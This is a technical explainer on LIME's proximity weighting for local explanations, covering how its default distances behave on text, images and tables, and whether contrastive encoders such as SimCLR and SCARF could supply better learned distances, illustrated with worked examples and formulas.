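# Contrastive-learning encoders as proximity weights for local explanations

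## How LIME explains one prediction and what the proximity weight does

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) explains a single output of a machine-learning model that is too complicated to read directly. It makes altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those records. Each copy has a proximity weight, computed from its distance to the original, which gives copies that resemble the original more influence on the fit. The standard distances are crude because they compare feature values column by column or depend on how many words or image patches are missing. Since 2019, researchers have tried distances learned by neural networks instead. Some recent attempts use contrastive training, which pulls a network's representations of paired inputs together and pushes those of other inputs apart.

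Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited it, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

### Why explain a single prediction

A model can score well on test data for bad reasons. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) retells a medical case in which a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients fastest and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait for treatment would have made asthmatic patients wait. Accuracy figures would not expose this fault, but explanations of a few individual predictions would list asthma as lowering the risk, which a doctor would object to.

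Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

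They also tested whether explanations change how people judge a classifier. They deliberately trained a bad one on photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

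All of these explanations are local. A handful of coefficients cannot summarise a network with millions of parameters, but the network's output may change roughly linearly close to one input. The explanation holds only near that input, so a feature that matters for one patient may be irrelevant for another.

### The procedure

LIME explains a model, the black box f, by querying it, without access to its internals. The instance x is the input whose prediction is being explained, and the surrogate g is a simple model that imitates f near x. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one chosen class, and LIME explains each class separately.

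LIME begins by making neighbours of x. What a neighbour is depends on the data:

- **Tables.** The standard software cuts each numeric column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For every neighbour it picks a bin at random in each column, then draws a value inside that bin. It treats the columns independently, even where they are correlated. Garreau and von Luxburg describe this default, which produces 5,000 neighbours. Other set-ups skip the bins: *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 200 neighbours made with Gaussian noise.
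- **Text.** LIME deletes words. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out, it draws the number of distinct words to remove, then draws which ones, and removes every occurrence of each.
- **Images.** LIME splits the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and hides each with probability one half. A hidden patch takes on its own average colour, according to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*.

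Each neighbour z is also described by z′, a list of ones and zeros that a person can read. A one means that a word or image patch from x is still present, or that a column's value falls in the same bin as in x. The surrogate takes z′ as its input, whatever form of input the black box needs.

Next LIME queries the black box for f(z) at every neighbour. It then gives each neighbour its proximity weight, using an exponential kernel:

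π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / (2σ²))

Here D(x, z) is the distance between the instance and the neighbour, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The weight is 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The kernel in the original paper omits the 2, while *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) gives the version with the 2 as LIME's default. The curve has the same shape either way, but a width of σ in the original formula corresponds to σ/√2 in this one, so widths from different papers are not always comparable.

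The surrogate is the solution of a weighted fitting problem:

argmin over g in G of Σ_z π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

G is the family of permitted surrogates, usually linear models. The sum runs over all neighbours. Each term is the squared difference between the black box's output and the surrogate's, multiplied by the proximity weight, so an error on a close neighbour adds more to the sum than an equal error on a distant one. For a linear surrogate, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d, where d is the number of readable parts and the w's are the coefficients to find.

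Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K non-zero coefficients. They choose the K features with the lasso, a regression method that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those features by least squares. By default, the software fits with ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients a little by adding a multiple of the sum of their squares to the loss. Garreau and von Luxburg found virtually no difference between this ridge fit and weighted least squares when there were thousands of neighbours and the kernel was wide.

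The coefficients are the explanation, and a positive one means that the word, patch or range of values raises the prediction. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives the example of a YouTube comment that a decision tree marks as spam: "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". Five of its neighbours appear below. Their weights use the default text distance, which is 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept, and the default width of 0.25.

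| Words left in the comment | Probability of spam | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The probability is 0.99 when the text includes "channel!" and 0.17 when it doesn't, so LIME gives "channel!" a large positive coefficient. The other words in the chapter's output get coefficients of zero.

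### What the weight changes

In the spam example the weights hardly matter, because the rule "0.17, plus 0.82 if 'channel!' is present" reproduces all five rows and so has no error under any weighting. The weights matter when no permitted surrogate can match the black box on every neighbour, because they then determine how the surrogate's errors are distributed among the neighbours.

In a toy example with one feature, the black box is f(z) = z², the instance is x = 1, the kernel width is σ = 1, and the neighbours are at 0, 1, 2 and 4. The true slope of f at the instance is 2. The table gives each neighbour's weight under the ordinary distance and under an invented one that puts 4 close to the instance and 0 far from it.

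| Neighbour z | f(z) | Ordinary distance | Weight | Alternative distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.61 |

With equal weights and no penalty, the best straight line has a slope of 4.1, because the distant point at 4 pulls it up. Weighting by the ordinary distance gives a slope of 2.2, close to the true value, while weighting by the alternative distance gives 5.0. These two weighted fits use the same neighbours, black-box outputs, kernel width and set of four weights. They differ only in which neighbour gets which weight, and that alone more than doubles the slope. The alternative distance is clearly the worse one here because the slope of z² is known, but with a real black box there is no known right answer to check against.

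### Sampling, distance and width

What counts as "local" in LIME therefore depends on which neighbours the method draws, which distance D it uses, and which width σ turns that distance into a weight. These settings are separate, though easy to confuse because changing any of them changes the neighbourhood. In the lime package's documentation, the explainer for tables has separate arguments for the sampling method, the distance metric and the kernel width. *bLIMEy* (2019), a framework for building surrogate explainers from interchangeable parts, also makes sampling a separate step and treats distance weighting as an option in the fitting step.

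LIME's sampling limits what the proximity weights can do. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured how far LIME's image neighbours lie from the original on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The typical distance was about 0.7 times the length of the original image's pixel vector, which is not close. Tan and colleagues also proved that weighting neighbours is equivalent to drawing them in proportion to their weights, once the penalty is rescaled to match. A new distance therefore changes the emphasis among inputs the sampler could already produce, but cannot add others.

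The kernel width determines how quickly a sample's weight falls with its distance from the instance being explained. A very wide kernel makes LIME fit the black box almost globally, while a very narrow one leaves almost no samples with enough weight to affect the fit. Choosing the width is a separate problem, and it is harder when a new distance measure uses different units.

Clean examples of changing only the distance D are scarcer than one might expect. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) is one. It keeps LIME's binned sampling for tables but measures the straight-line distance between raw values, whereas the default counts the columns that fall in a different bin. The two can differ greatly, because a value just across a bin boundary is a full mismatch by the default count but almost no distance away in raw terms. Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless regarded their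 distance as a smoothed version of the default with the same behaviour, so a new D may not change much.

ALIME, a 2019 variant, computes distance using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress inputs and rebuild them. As Tan and colleagues describe it, ALIME also generates neighbours by adding Gaussian noise to the instance, and it drops the penalty term. Any improvement over ordinary LIME may therefore come from the learned distance or from the sampling.

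Some methods related to LIME have no distance function for an encoder to replace. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear surrogate to inputs with parts switched on and off, but its weights come from a fixed formula based on how many parts are present. The formula is chosen so that the coefficients equal Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing credit among players. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count the choice of local neighbourhood among the assumptions behind such methods and want papers to report it along with the explanation, which for LIME means reporting all three settings.

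### Judging the result

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measure it on the generated neighbours with the R² score:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ(f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the average black-box output over those neighbours. A score of 1 means perfect imitation. Zero means that the surrogate does no better than always answering with the average, and a negative score means that it does worse. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports the root-mean-square error instead, the typical size of the gap in the black box's own units, for which lower is better. The words "on a stated set of inputs" matter in both cases, because a surrogate can fit the nearest neighbours well and the whole sample badly.

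Stability is how little the explanation changes when the method runs again on the same instance. LIME draws its neighbours at random, so two runs fit two different samples. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeat the explanation many times and average the cosine similarity between pairs of coefficient vectors, where 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. *ABLE* (2025) defines stability more broadly, also requiring the explanation to stay similar when a little noise is added to the instance. LIME can be unstable even by the narrower definition. When Tan and colleagues explained one image twice with different random seeds and 16,384 neighbours each time, the overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stadler and colleagues warn that a feature's coefficient can even change sign between runs. However, a method that returned the same coefficients for every input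 would be perfectly stable but useless, so high stability does not prove fidelity.

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. The distance between two embeddings can serve as D, in which case the encoder affects only the weights. The surrogate still uses the readable list z′, so its coefficients refer to words, image patches and ranges of values, and readers don't have to interpret the embedding.

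## What the default distances measure and what they miss

LIME's default distances count how many words, patches or binned columns differ between the instance and a neighbour. The count does not depend on which part changed or by how much.

### Deleted words and hidden patches

For text, LIME takes the cosine distance between two lists of ones and zeros, the neighbour's and the instance's own, which contains only ones. Mardaoui and Garreau showed what this amounts to. If a neighbour lacks s of the instance's d distinct words, the dot product of the two lists is d − s and their lengths are √(d − s) and √d, so

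D = 1 − (d − s) / (√(d − s) · √d) = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

The formula now depends only on the number of deletions. With the default width of 0.25, the proximity weight is exp(−D²/0.125). The table shows this weight for copies of a six-word review, "the film was not very good".

| Words left | Words deleted | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| film was not very good | 1 | 0.087 | 0.94 |
| the film was very good | 1 | 0.087 | 0.94 |
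| film not good | 3 | 0.293 | 0.50 |
| the was very | 3 | 0.293 | 0.50 |

Deleting "not" reverses the verdict, but the resulting copy gets the same weight as one missing only "the". The copy "film not good" keeps the verdict but gets about half that weight, the same as the meaningless "the was very".

The formula depends on the share of words deleted, so length matters too. A 60-word review missing ten words gets the same 0.94, and one missing only "not" gets 0.999. Removing a word that occurs ten times still counts as one deletion.

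The weights favour neighbours that have lost few words. LIME is equally likely to delete any number of words from one to all of them, so a sixth of the neighbours of a six-word review have lost a single word. Those neighbours carry 38% of the total weight, while the third that have lost five or six words carry about 2%. Interpreto, a separate library with its own version of LIME, also computes the distance from the list of deleted parts and uses cosine by default, so its default distance also depends only on how many parts were deleted.

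Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the image version uses the same formula, with patches in place of words. Every patch counts equally, regardless of its size or content. A patch of plain sky counts as much as one containing an animal's face, even though replacing the sky with its average colour barely alters the picture.

However, the sampling differs because each patch has an even chance of being hidden, so almost every copy is missing about half its patches. Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs had 60 patches on average. With that many, about 97% of copies have between 22 and 38 patches hidden, and their weights range from 0.72 down to 0.29. A copy with one hidden patch would have a weight of 0.999, but such copies almost never occur.

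### Tables: a weight that never gets small

For tables, the default is the straight-line distance between the lists of ones and zeros. If k of the d columns have changed bin, that distance is √k. The default width is 0.75√d, so the weight is

exp(−k / (2 · 0.5625 · d)) = exp(−k / (1.125d))

The weight is smallest when every column has changed bin, so k = d. It is then exp(−0.889), or 0.41, however many columns the table has. A neighbour that differs from the instance in every column's bin therefore counts 41% as much as one that matches it in all of them.

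The library's code matches this derivation. Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the module for tables, sets the width to 0.75√d, where d is the number of columns. It computes the kernel as the square root of exp(−D²/width²), which equals exp(−D²/(2 · width²)). Stadler and colleagues give the same width, but Garreau and von Luxburg write it as √(0.75d), which would put the floor at 0.51.

In practice, most weights fall in an even narrower range than 0.41 to 1. With quartile bins, a random value lands in the instance's own bin about one time in four. So in a ten-column table, 98% of neighbours have at least five changed bins, which gives them weights between 0.41 and 0.64.

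Garreau and von Luxburg note that when the width is large, the weighting becomes redundant, and LIME might as well give every neighbour a weight of 1. They also worked out what the surrogate's coefficients are in that case. With four bins and many neighbours, the coefficient for column j is

4/3 · (average of f when column j is in the instance's bin − average of f over all neighbours)

Both averages run over the whole range of all the other columns, so neither is local. This can give a coefficient the wrong sign, as an invented loan model shows. Suppose the model outputs 0.5 for applicants without high debt. High debt, meaning the top quartile, raises the output by 0.3 for applicants in the top quartile of income and lowers it by 0.3 for everyone else. For an applicant with high income and high debt, the debt contributes +0.3. With equal weights, the surrogate's coefficient for debt is −0.15,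 because three quarters of the neighbours have lower incomes. LIME's default weights only improve this to −0.14 in a ten-column table, and to −0.09 in a table with no columns besides income and debt.

Reducing the kernel width from its default of 2.37 for ten columns to below about 0.67 would correct the sign. But a neighbour with seven changed bins would then have a weight under 0.0005, and most neighbours have at least that many. This problem arises because the count of changed bins treats all ten columns alike, while only a change in income alters the effect of debt.

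Binning also discards information within each column. Moving to the next quartile adds as much distance as moving to the opposite end of the range, and a move within the top quartile adds none, however large. For a categorical feature such as occupation, any two different values count as a full mismatch. Garreau and von Luxburg found that two instances in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, and confirmed this on a model trained on wine data. They suggest using more bins, or none, if the exact values matter.

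When binning is on, the code passes only the columns of ones and zeros to the distance function, so choosing another metric in the library does not restore the original values. A different metric can only change how the number of mismatches becomes a distance. To use an encoder, a programmer has to compute distances from the neighbours in their original form.

### Raw distances and their own problems

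Stadler and colleagues leave out binning because they think it loses information. Without binning, the LIME library divides each numeric column by its standard deviation and measures the straight-line distance between the rescaled rows. A neighbour's weight can then fall close to zero, and Stadler and colleagues complain that LIME uses many queries on neighbours that barely affect the explanation. At the default kernel width, weights fall this low mainly in tables with few columns, or when the instance is unusual and the neighbours are centred on the average record.

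Wide tables have the opposite problem. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) point out that in high-dimensional data generally, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest as the number of columns grows. The table below shows the calculated effect for LIME, assuming that the neighbours follow independent normal distributions centred on the instance and that the width is the default. Each range covers the middle 90% of neighbours.

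| Columns | Distance from the instance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 to 2.45 | 0.96 to 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.99 to 4.28 | 0.70 to 0.20 |
| 100 | 8.83 to 11.15 | 0.50 to 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 30.5 to 32.8 | 0.44 to 0.38 |

The kernel separates near neighbours from far ones when the data have two columns, but with a thousand columns it gives almost every neighbour the same weight. The problem is often less severe in real data, because correlated columns make the records vary in fewer ways than the number of columns implies. LIME draws each column independently, so its neighbours lack the correlations that would reduce the problem.

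Visani and colleagues observe that limiting the explanation to a few features doesn't help either, because LIME computes the weights before it selects the features. In their example, a credit-scoring model with 100 variables, LIME gave low and nearly equal importance to almost all of them. They attribute this to the kernel, which is plausible, but a boosted-tree model with 100 inputs may really depend on many of them, and one example isn't enough to tell which cause is responsible. They advise reducing the number of variables before training the model.

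Irrelevant columns do harm in a less obvious way. The kernel is a product with one factor per column:

exp(−Σ Δ_j² / (2σ²)) = Π exp(−Δ_j² / (2σ²))

where Δ_j is the difference in column j. Because the draws are independent, the factors from columns that the black box ignores average out if there are enough neighbours. The default width, however, grows with the number of columns, whether or not they matter. Suppose that two columns determine the output and a neighbour is one standard deviation away in both. In a table with only those two columns, its weight is 0.41. Add 98 irrelevant columns and the factor for the two that matter rises to 0.98, so a difference that used to cost more than half the weight now costs 2%. Keeping the old width is no solution, because a typical neighbour in the 100-column table would then have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁹.

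The library rescales features because, in raw units, a difference of 1,000 euros in income would far outweigh a difference of 30 years in age. Rescaling assumes that one standard deviation of income matters as much as one standard deviation of age. The library also adds 1 to the squared distance for a mismatch in a categorical column, so a different occupation counts as much as a shift of one standard deviation in a numerical column, though nothing about the prediction task justifies treating the two as equal.

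When columns are correlated, straight-line distance can also place a nearly impossible record close to the instance. Suppose height and arm span have a correlation of 0.95, and the instance is a person of average height and arm span. One neighbour is a standard deviation above average in both. Another is a standard deviation above average in height but a standard deviation below in arm span. Both are √2 from the instance, and in a two-column table both have a weight of 0.41. Yet if the two measurements follow a joint normal distribution, the second combination is hundreds of millions of times rarer. LIME readily produces such records because its sampling does not account for the correlation.

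Such records matter because a black box can do anything on inputs that never occur. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compared two models, f and f′, when a method removes some features and fills the gaps with other values. If neither model's output ever exceeds B in size, the gap between their average outputs on the filled-in inputs is at most

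(largest gap between f and f′ on realistic inputs) · Q + 2B · (1 − Q)

where Q is the probability that a filled-in input is realistic. When Q is 1, models that agree on all realistic inputs must receive the same attributions. When Q is near 0 the bound is 2B, which holds for any two models and so guarantees nothing. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers modified models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME. Filling the gaps with values that fit the remaining features would remove the weakness in principle, although estimating which values fit is difficult and prone to error. A better proximity weight could at least reduce the influence of impossible records.

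### What the counts get right

LIME gives sensible answers with the default distances on models simple enough to check, which is a serious argument for them. Mardaoui and Garreau derived a formula for the coefficients that text LIME converges to on small decision trees. One of their trees outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words. Those three words got large coefficients and the rest got coefficients near zero, as predicted.

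They also studied linear models whose inputs are TF-IDF scores, which weight each word by its frequency in the document and its rarity elsewhere. LIME's coefficient for a word was about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's score. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide kernel, but the experiments matched this result at the default width.

Garreau and Mardaoui analysed an image detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of a given shape is bright. If the whole shape lies inside one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spans p patches and the kernel is wide, each of those patches gets about 1/2^(p−1), even if it contains only a sliver of the shape.

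The results for tabular data are more mixed. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME ignores columns the model doesn't use and that, when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's. But the proportionality factor can be zero. In one experiment with ten columns, switching from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero because the instance then sat in the middle bin of each column. The bins cause this fault, not the weights. They also found that LIME can give misleading explanations of models that divide the input space into boxes, such as decision trees.

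The linear results support the default distances less than they appear to, because even a very poor distance would pass the same tests. For an image model that is linear in the pixels, hiding a patch changes the output by a fixed amount, whatever else is hidden. The surrogate can therefore match the model exactly, and fitting it gives the same coefficients under almost any weights. For linear models of tabular data, the coefficients do not depend on the kernel width.

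Trees are a better test because the weights affect their explanations. For example, a tree might output 1, for positive, when the six-word review contains "good" and lacks "not", and 0 otherwise. With unlimited neighbours and no penalty, equal weights give a coefficient of −0.47 for "not" and 0.53 for "good", while LIME's default weights give −0.66 and 0.34. The default weights rank "not" as more important, which is better for this review because deleting "not" alone changes the output from 0 to 1, while deleting "good" alone leaves it at 0. These weights ignore meaning, but they improved the explanation here by favouring copies with few deletions.

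Counting is also neutral between words. Every word has the same chance of deletion and the same effect on the weight, so any difference between two words' coefficients comes from the black box and from chance in the sampling. If a distance treats some words as more important than others, those differences in importance may also affect the explanation. It is also not obvious that "the film was very good" should get a low weight. The surrogate's estimate of the effect of "not" depends on copies like this one that lack the word, and it would be impossible if they all had a weight of zero.

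### Repairs that need no learning

Some of these faults have simple remedies. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlation by using the covariance matrix of the data. In the height example, it puts the plausible neighbour at a distance of 1.0 and the implausible one at 6.3, so at the same kernel width their weights become 0.63 and practically zero. However, the Mahalanobis distance captures only linear relationships between columns and does not reflect which columns matter to the prediction.

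Another remedy applies to models that take several kinds of input at once, such as a photograph and a question about it. Suppose the photograph has 60 patches and the question has six words. If LIME pooled all 66 parts, deleting the entire question would count the same as hiding six patches, and both copies would have a weight of 0.98. Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, count each kind of input separately:

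1. For each kind of input, compute the share of its parts that are missing.
2. Divide that share by its interquartile range over all the neighbours, which is the spread of the middle half of the values.
3. Average the results over the kinds of input to get D.
4. Set σ to the median of D and compute the weight as exp(−D²/σ²).

If the sampler removes each part with probability one half, the interquartile range is 0.1 for the photograph and 0.33 for the question. Deleting the whole question then gives D = 1.5 and a weight of 0.81, while hiding six patches gives D = 0.5 and a weight of 0.98. The median rule also removes the floor that affects tables. Half the neighbours always have a weight of at most 0.37, and in this example a copy with everything missing has a weight of 0.02.

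Qin and colleagues tested LEMON on visual question answering against two other explainers for mixed inputs, DIME and MM-SHAP. They scored faithfulness by deleting the highest-ranked parts of the input first and measuring how far the model's output fell. With the image-and-text model CLIP as the black box, LEMON scored 1.10, DIME 1.28 and MM-SHAP 0.76, where higher is better, and LEMON needed far fewer queries than either. These scores can't be attributed to LEMON's distance, because LEMON also fits a different kind of surrogate. Within the question, the distance is still a count, so removing "not" changes it as much as removing "the".

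## What distance a contrastive encoder learns

A contrastive encoder learns its distance from pairs of inputs that count as alike, so the result depends heavily on the choice of pairs.

### One training step

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, described SimCLR, a recipe for photographs. One step of training goes like this:

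1. Take a batch of N photographs and make two altered copies of each by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. The two copies of one photograph form a positive pair.
2. Pass every copy x through the encoder f to get its embedding, h = f(x).
3. Pass h through a projection head g, a small network that serves only during training, to get z = g(h).
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the z vectors for every two copies in the batch. This is their dot product after scaling both to length 1.
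5. Compute the loss and change f and g slightly to reduce it.

When training ends, Chen and colleagues throw away g and keep f.

The loss is a version of InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. For copy i with partner j, it is

loss = −log [ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including the partner. The temperature τ is a positive number fixed in advance. The fraction in brackets works like the probability of picking the right partner from the batch, and the loss is zero when that probability is 1.

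A batch of two photographs gives four copies, so each copy has three candidates. Suppose one copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two.

| Candidate | Similarity | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.9988 |
| Other copy | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.0009 |
| Other copy | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.0003 |

The loss is 0.67 at τ = 1 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1. Pushing the other two copies away would therefore reduce the loss a lot at the higher temperature but hardly at all at the lower one.

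Temperature also determines which inputs get pushed hardest. Wang and Liu (2020) showed in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that the push on each non-partner is proportional to its probability. In the example, the nearer of the two gets 52% of the push at τ = 1 and 73% at τ = 0.1. At very low temperatures, only the nearest non-partner matters. In Wang and Liu's encoders, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the embeddings were spread more evenly at τ = 0.07 than at 0.2, but photographs of the same kind of object were also farther apart. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on SimCLR's embeddings, and its accuracy on ImageNet was 59.7% at τ = 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1 and 58.0% at 1.

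So the same pairs can give different distances. In one experiment in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the embeddings varied across an effective 67.7 dimensions at one temperature and 27.9 at another.

### SCARF: pairs for tables

Cropping and blurring make no sense for a row of a table. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SCARF*, make the pairs by corrupting rows instead:

1. For each row in the batch, pick a random share c of the columns.
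2. Replace the value in each of those columns with one drawn from the same column elsewhere in the training data. The draw ignores the row's other values, so it follows the column's marginal distribution.
3. Pair the original row with the corrupted one, and pass both through the encoder and the projection head.
4. Apply InfoNCE to the cosine similarities, and update both networks.
5. Discard the projection head when training ends.

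SCARF changes only one member of each pair, whereas SimCLR alters both. SCARF's defaults are c = 0.6, τ = 1 and batches of 128 rows. In a table with ten columns, it therefore replaces six values, and the pair shares the other four, plus any replacement that happens to equal the original.

With τ = 1, the partner's probability is always low. Even if the partner has a similarity of 1 and the other 127 rows have similarities near 0, its probability is only about 2%, compared with 0.8% by chance. Bahri and colleagues nevertheless found that performance was stable across temperatures and across corruption rates from 50% to 80%.

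The SCARF paper tested its method on 69 classification tables by pretraining a network and then training it further with labels. SCARF pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 2.35% relative to no pretraining, counting only tables with a noticeable difference. An autoencoder that used the same corruption gained 2.24%, so the contrastive loss itself added little when all the labels were available. It added more when only a quarter of the training rows had labels, where SCARF gained 3.69% and the autoencoder gained 1.70%. These results don't test the distances directly, because the further training changes the encoder and adds a classifier on top.

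Competing methods have also improved. According to *TabICLv2* (2026), deep learning models now match or beat boosted decision trees, long the most accurate method for tables, on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Many recent models build on TabPFN, which takes labelled and new rows together and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports that TabPFN learned from millions of synthetic tables, and that extra training on real tables improved its results on 29 small tables. TabPFN 3 accepts up to a million training rows, according to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026).

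SCARF's published tests predate all of these models, and direct comparisons are hard to find. SCARF is probably no longer the first choice for accurate predictions. But predictive accuracy doesn't show whether its distances are useful, because a model can predict well without placing rows at meaningful distances from one another.

### The pairs decide what the encoder ignores

Chen and colleagues found that different crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little else. SimCLR therefore distorts the colours, but this also trains the network to treat a red tomato and a green one as nearly the same, which is a problem if the black box sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

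There is a precise version of this point. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that InfoNCE reaches its minimum when, up to a constant, s/τ equals

log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The probability that the pair-making procedure produces a and b together is p(a, b), and the probability of getting them together by chance is p(a) · p(b). *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (2022) calls the ratio p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) the positive-pair kernel and describes contrastive training as a way of approximating it. An ideal encoder thus places two inputs close together when the procedure would pair them much more often than chance.

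Suppose that a table's columns are independent, that each has four equally common values, and that SCARF replaces each column's value with probability 0.6. A column in which the two rows match multiplies the ratio by 0.6 + 0.4/0.25 = 2.2, and a column in which they differ multiplies it by 0.6. Each mismatch therefore lowers the log of the ratio by 1.30, whichever column it is in, so the log depends only on the number of mismatches, which is LIME's count of changed bins. On such a table, a perfectly trained SCARF encoder would give no information beyond LIME's default distance.

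It can differ from the count when columns depend on each other, but the difference is not always an improvement. The table gives the ratio for three neighbours of the row (no, no) when there are two yes-or-no columns, each split evenly.

| Neighbour | Ratio if the columns are independent | Ratio if they always agree in real data |
|---|---|---|
| no, no | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| no, yes | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| yes, yes | 0.36 | 0.31 |

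The squared distance between ideal embeddings grows in proportion to the fall in the log of the ratio. When the columns are independent, the squared distance from (no, no) to (no, yes) is half that to (yes, yes). When the columns always agree, (no, yes) is an impossible record, yet its squared distance from (no, no) is only 31% of that to (yes, yes). SCARF's corruption creates such records and pairs them with real ones, so the encoder learns to treat the odd value as corruption and ignore it. The Mahalanobis distance instead places impossible combinations farther away. A real encoder only approximates the ideal one, so these figures indicate a tendency rather than predict what a given network will do.

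Other kinds of pair teach the encoder to ignore other things.

| Kind of pair | How two inputs become a pair | What the encoder learns to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs | Cropping, colour distortion and blurring | Framing, tint and sharpness |
| Corrupted rows | Random replacement of values | Single values that clash with the rest of the row |
| Same label | Two inputs belong to one class | Whatever does not help to tell the classes apart |
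| Matched texts | Two sentences mean much the same, as paraphrases do | Wording |

The first two kinds are self-supervised, so they need no human labels. Label-based pairs add information about the task, so they can teach the encoder to ignore irrelevant columns. But they treat a borderline member of a class like a typical one, even though the black box may give the two very different probabilities.

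An encoder trained on text pairs may place the film review close to the same review with "not" deleted, even though the deletion reverses the verdict. The two versions share a topic and nearly all their words. If the other sentences in a batch are random, they will rarely include the version without "not", so the loss does little to separate the two. To correct this, training has to include contradictory sentences as non-partners.

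In all four cases, training never queries the black box. An encoder can therefore learn to place two inputs close together even when the black box gives them very different outputs, and training would not reveal the mistake.

Someone who already knows which distance they want can train an encoder to learn it. *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (2026) considers a version of InfoNCE that weights each pair by exp(−d_ij), where d_ij is any chosen dissimilarity. If the loss reaches its theoretical lower bound, the squared distance between embeddings i and j equals d_ij plus a constant, so the hard part is choosing d_ij.

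### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split the contrastive loss into two parts. They consider embeddings of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. As the number M of non-partners grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) · E[f(x)·f(y)] + E_x[ log E_x′[ exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) ] ]

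where E means an average, x and y are partners, and x′ is a random input. The first term is smallest under perfect alignment, when partners have identical embeddings. The second is smallest under perfect uniformity, when embeddings cover the sphere evenly, provided that an encoder can achieve this.

The two goals can conflict. Wang and Isola note that no encoder achieves both when the pairs come from a finite dataset, because all the copies of one input would share a single point. With SCARF the conflict is worse. In a ten-column table, row A can keep its first four values and draw row B's values for the other six. Row B can become the same record by drawing A's first four values and, in two other columns, drawing its own values again. Perfect alignment would put A, B and the shared record at one point. The same argument applies to every other pair of rows, so every distance would be zero.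 In practice, SCARF learns a compromise between this collapse and an even spread.

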